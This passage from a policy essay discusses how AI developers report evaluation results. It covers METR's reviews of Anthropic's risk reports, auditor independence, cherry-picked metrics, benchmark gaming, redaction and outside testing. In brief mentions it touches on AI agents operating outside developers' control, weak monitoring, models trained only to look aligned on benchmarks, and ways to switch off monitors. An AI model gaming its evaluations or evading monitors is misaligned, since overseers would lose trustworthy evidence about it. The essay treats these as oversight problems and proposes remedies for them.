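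METR reviewed this section in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

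The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report. The material withheld from the public version didn't change their overall verdict on the risk, but examples in it led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. *Anthropic's August 2026 risk report reading it for the cybers* (2026), a blog post, explains that the company kept specific weaknesses out of the public version so that they wouldn't end up in search engines or in the training data of future models.

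METR had much more access when it studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public report stated that AI had made this research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version included a central estimate just below 2 and a concession that the true factor might plausibly be higher. METR used figures in that version to calculate that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

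The public sentence could be correct and still not show how close the call was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A shared concept for research speed-up, with required entries for the central estimate and the range, would have shown the uncertainty that "not yet" hid.

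#### Independence

Financial auditors must follow legal rules on independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets some of its own, under which evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR took no payment for its work on research speed-up, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would probably have to withdraw, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time. The argument about access is more serious. METR's published criticisms are some evidence that personal ties haven't silenced it, but it couldn't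 continue an audit after losing access, however honest its staff are. A legal right of inspection would solve that problem.

Some checks need much less trust. If a developer files an attack success rate, an auditor with access to the replies can check a random sample against a written success rule. If the auditor checks 300 replies and finds no grading mistakes, they can be 95% confident that the grader is wrong on less than about 1% of replies, because $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. If the success rule is vague, the auditor can't decide what counts as a mistake.

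### Flattering definitions

Developers can choose the version of a measure that suits them, and METR's work at Anthropic shows how much the results can vary. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's own capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. A company might prefer to report 1.1 to reassure a regulator or 2.9 to impress investors.

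A taxonomy can't remove the temptation, but it can require a reference measure next to the developer's preferred one. It could also require the date the developer chose its definition, so that readers can tell whether the developer had already seen the results. Developers would still need to help write the reference measures, because they know the most about how the tests can fail. The FASB handles the equivalent conflict of interest by having full-time board members who must cut ties with their former employers.

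These rules do little about results that a developer never files. A company can run ten tests, report only the best three, and still define those three correctly. Making certain tests compulsory or requiring developers to register important tests before running them would limit this selection, but either would need a regulator or an auditor with access to the developer's records.

### Metrics that become targets

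If every developer must file a result, developers also have a reason to game it. A company can raise its reported profit for a year by postponing useful spending, and an AI developer can train a model to do well on the test. Cotra warns that it is hard to tell whether a model that scores well on alignment benchmarks is well behaved or has only been trained to score well on them.

One defence is to keep the questions secret. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST's new AITE programme tests models on data they haven't seen, starting with models that handle both images and text. Secrecy is harder to maintain when a model runs only on its developer's servers, because the tester has to send the questions there. The questions then stay secret only if the developer agrees not to keep or study them.

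Developers can also train on similar tasks even when the questions are secret. A regulator could make that less rewarding by publishing a long list of possible tests and drawing a few at random. If, for example, it drew five of 50 tests each year, each test would have a 10% chance of being chosen, so a developer would gain little by preparing for any one of them. The results for each test would have gaps, though, because a test drawn one year would probably not be drawn the next. Running one or two tests every year would preserve a trend, but developers would know to prepare for those.

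### Definitions that outlive their tests

Lane notes that AI standards often lag behind the technology, particularly for generative AI. The title of a November 2026 report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and continues with the warning that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". A taxonomy written two years earlier might well have required SWE-bench Verified, and developers would now be filing results from a test that OpenAI has abandoned as faulty.

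Updating the taxonomy yearly, as in accounting, would help only partly, because developers release several models a year. Maintaining the definitions and the tests separately would be better. Definitions such as "success within *k* attempts" change slowly and could have a yearly update. The list of approved tests could change, with a new version number, whenever someone finds a serious fault.

When a definition changes, developers should report at least one model's results under both the old and new wording. Suppose a model scores 62% under the old definition and 48% under the new one, and its successor scores 55% under the new one. If the developer published only the 62% and 55% scores, performance would appear to have fallen, but the 48% score shows that the newer model improved by 7 points. Reporting both requires an extra test, which isn't worth running when the old definition was so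 flawed that nobody should use it to track progress.

Early standards carry other risks. Lane points out that governments can use technical standards to protect their own markets, and that no shared method exists for measuring what AI standards achieve. A taxonomy's supporters should therefore decide how to judge it before releasing it. They could count how many published results match another result in every context field, then repeat the count a year later. If the taxonomy became compulsory for the largest developers first, the others would provide a rough comparison group, though large and small developers differ in many other ways.

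### Results too sensitive to publish

Publishing some results would help attackers or competitors. METR states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers.

A developer could file the complete results with a regulator and publish a second version with the sensitive values removed. The public file should still list every fact, with an entry such as "withheld: security" or "withheld: commercial" in place of each removed value. XBRL's "nil" wouldn't be enough because it doesn't show why a value is missing. Security and commercial reasons also deserve different treatment, because publishing a way to switch off a monitor could cause harm, while publishing a speed-up might mainly reduce the developer's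 advantage over competitors.

California's law already works partly like this. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must say what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. METR's agreement with Anthropic adds something a label can't provide, because it lets METR disclose that redactions took place and whether its findings depended significantly on them. METR's earlier *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also examined the company's redactions, after METR had seen the full text.

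Confidential filing hurts safety research as well as readers. Cotra observes that social and legal obstacles make it hard for competitors to share details privately, so they learn about each other's safety methods mainly from public documents. If the useful details went only to a regulator, officials could compare the companies, but the companies couldn't copy each other's best safeguards.

### One outside tester for every model

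All these remedies rely on developers to run the tests and file the results. The main alternative to shared reporting is for one outside organization to run the same test on every model. Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis do this for general abilities, MLCommons does it for safety and jailbreaks, and government institutes test models too. Developers don't have to agree on a definition, because the tester's definition applies to every model.

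| | Shared reporting | Common outside test |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Small for each result, since the developer has already run the test | The tester pays for every run |
| Access | Developers can test unreleased models and switch safeguards off | Usually only what customers can use |
| Coverage | Any test a developer runs and chooses or has to file | Fewer tests, but also models from companies that report nothing |
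| Comparability | Depends on matching definitions and contexts | Built into the test |
| Main weakness | Selective reporting | One tester's mistakes affect every result |

A common test is a better choice than tagged reports for questions that a few thousand prompts can answer. It can start without a law or a committee, and anyone can run it on an open model, whose weights are free to download. A buyer who wants to know which of two models writes better code will learn more from one careful tester who tests both than from a dozen well-tagged system cards whose results come from different harnesses.

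Outside testing is much harder for the most serious risks. METR's study of research speed-up took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff about eleven weeks. Repeating it at all six companies in the White House accord would take about 165 person-weeks, more than three years of work for one person, and would cover only one kind of risk. Uplift trials need even more people. An outsider also needs the developer's permission to test a model without its safeguards.

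Some joint exercises show that wider access is possible. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Over the same four-week window, METR examined the risk that AI agents inside these companies could operate outside their developers' control. A single assessor can apply the same judgment to all four companies even when no single number would capture the risk. But the exercise depended on the companies' cooperation, and a company with something to hide could refuse to take part in the next one.

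### Using both

An outside tester could run a small set of common tests on every model, while developers reported their own results on those tests along with more specialised ones. The common tests would act as a check on the rest of each developer's report. Suppose a developer reports 80% on a common test and the outside tester gets 70%. If each used a separate random sample of 50 questions, the gap would be only 1.2 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. With 500 questions each, it would be 3.7 standard errors, and someone should look for a difference in the setup or a mistake.

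The ten-point gap would give an auditor a reason to examine the logs. It would not justify subtracting ten points from the developer's other scores, because a change of scaffold can help one model and hurt another, as the CORE-Bench results showed. Full contexts would make the auditor's job quicker. If the developer's file listed ten attempts per question and the outsider's listed one, the auditor could check that difference first.

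The same division of work would suit testing for dangerous capabilities. An outsider could give every new model a common biology test, and developers would have to file a detailed report on any model that scored above an agreed level. Expensive trials would then go to the models that most need them. The agreed level would only determine when to investigate, so developers could accept it without giving up their own thresholds for stronger safeguards.
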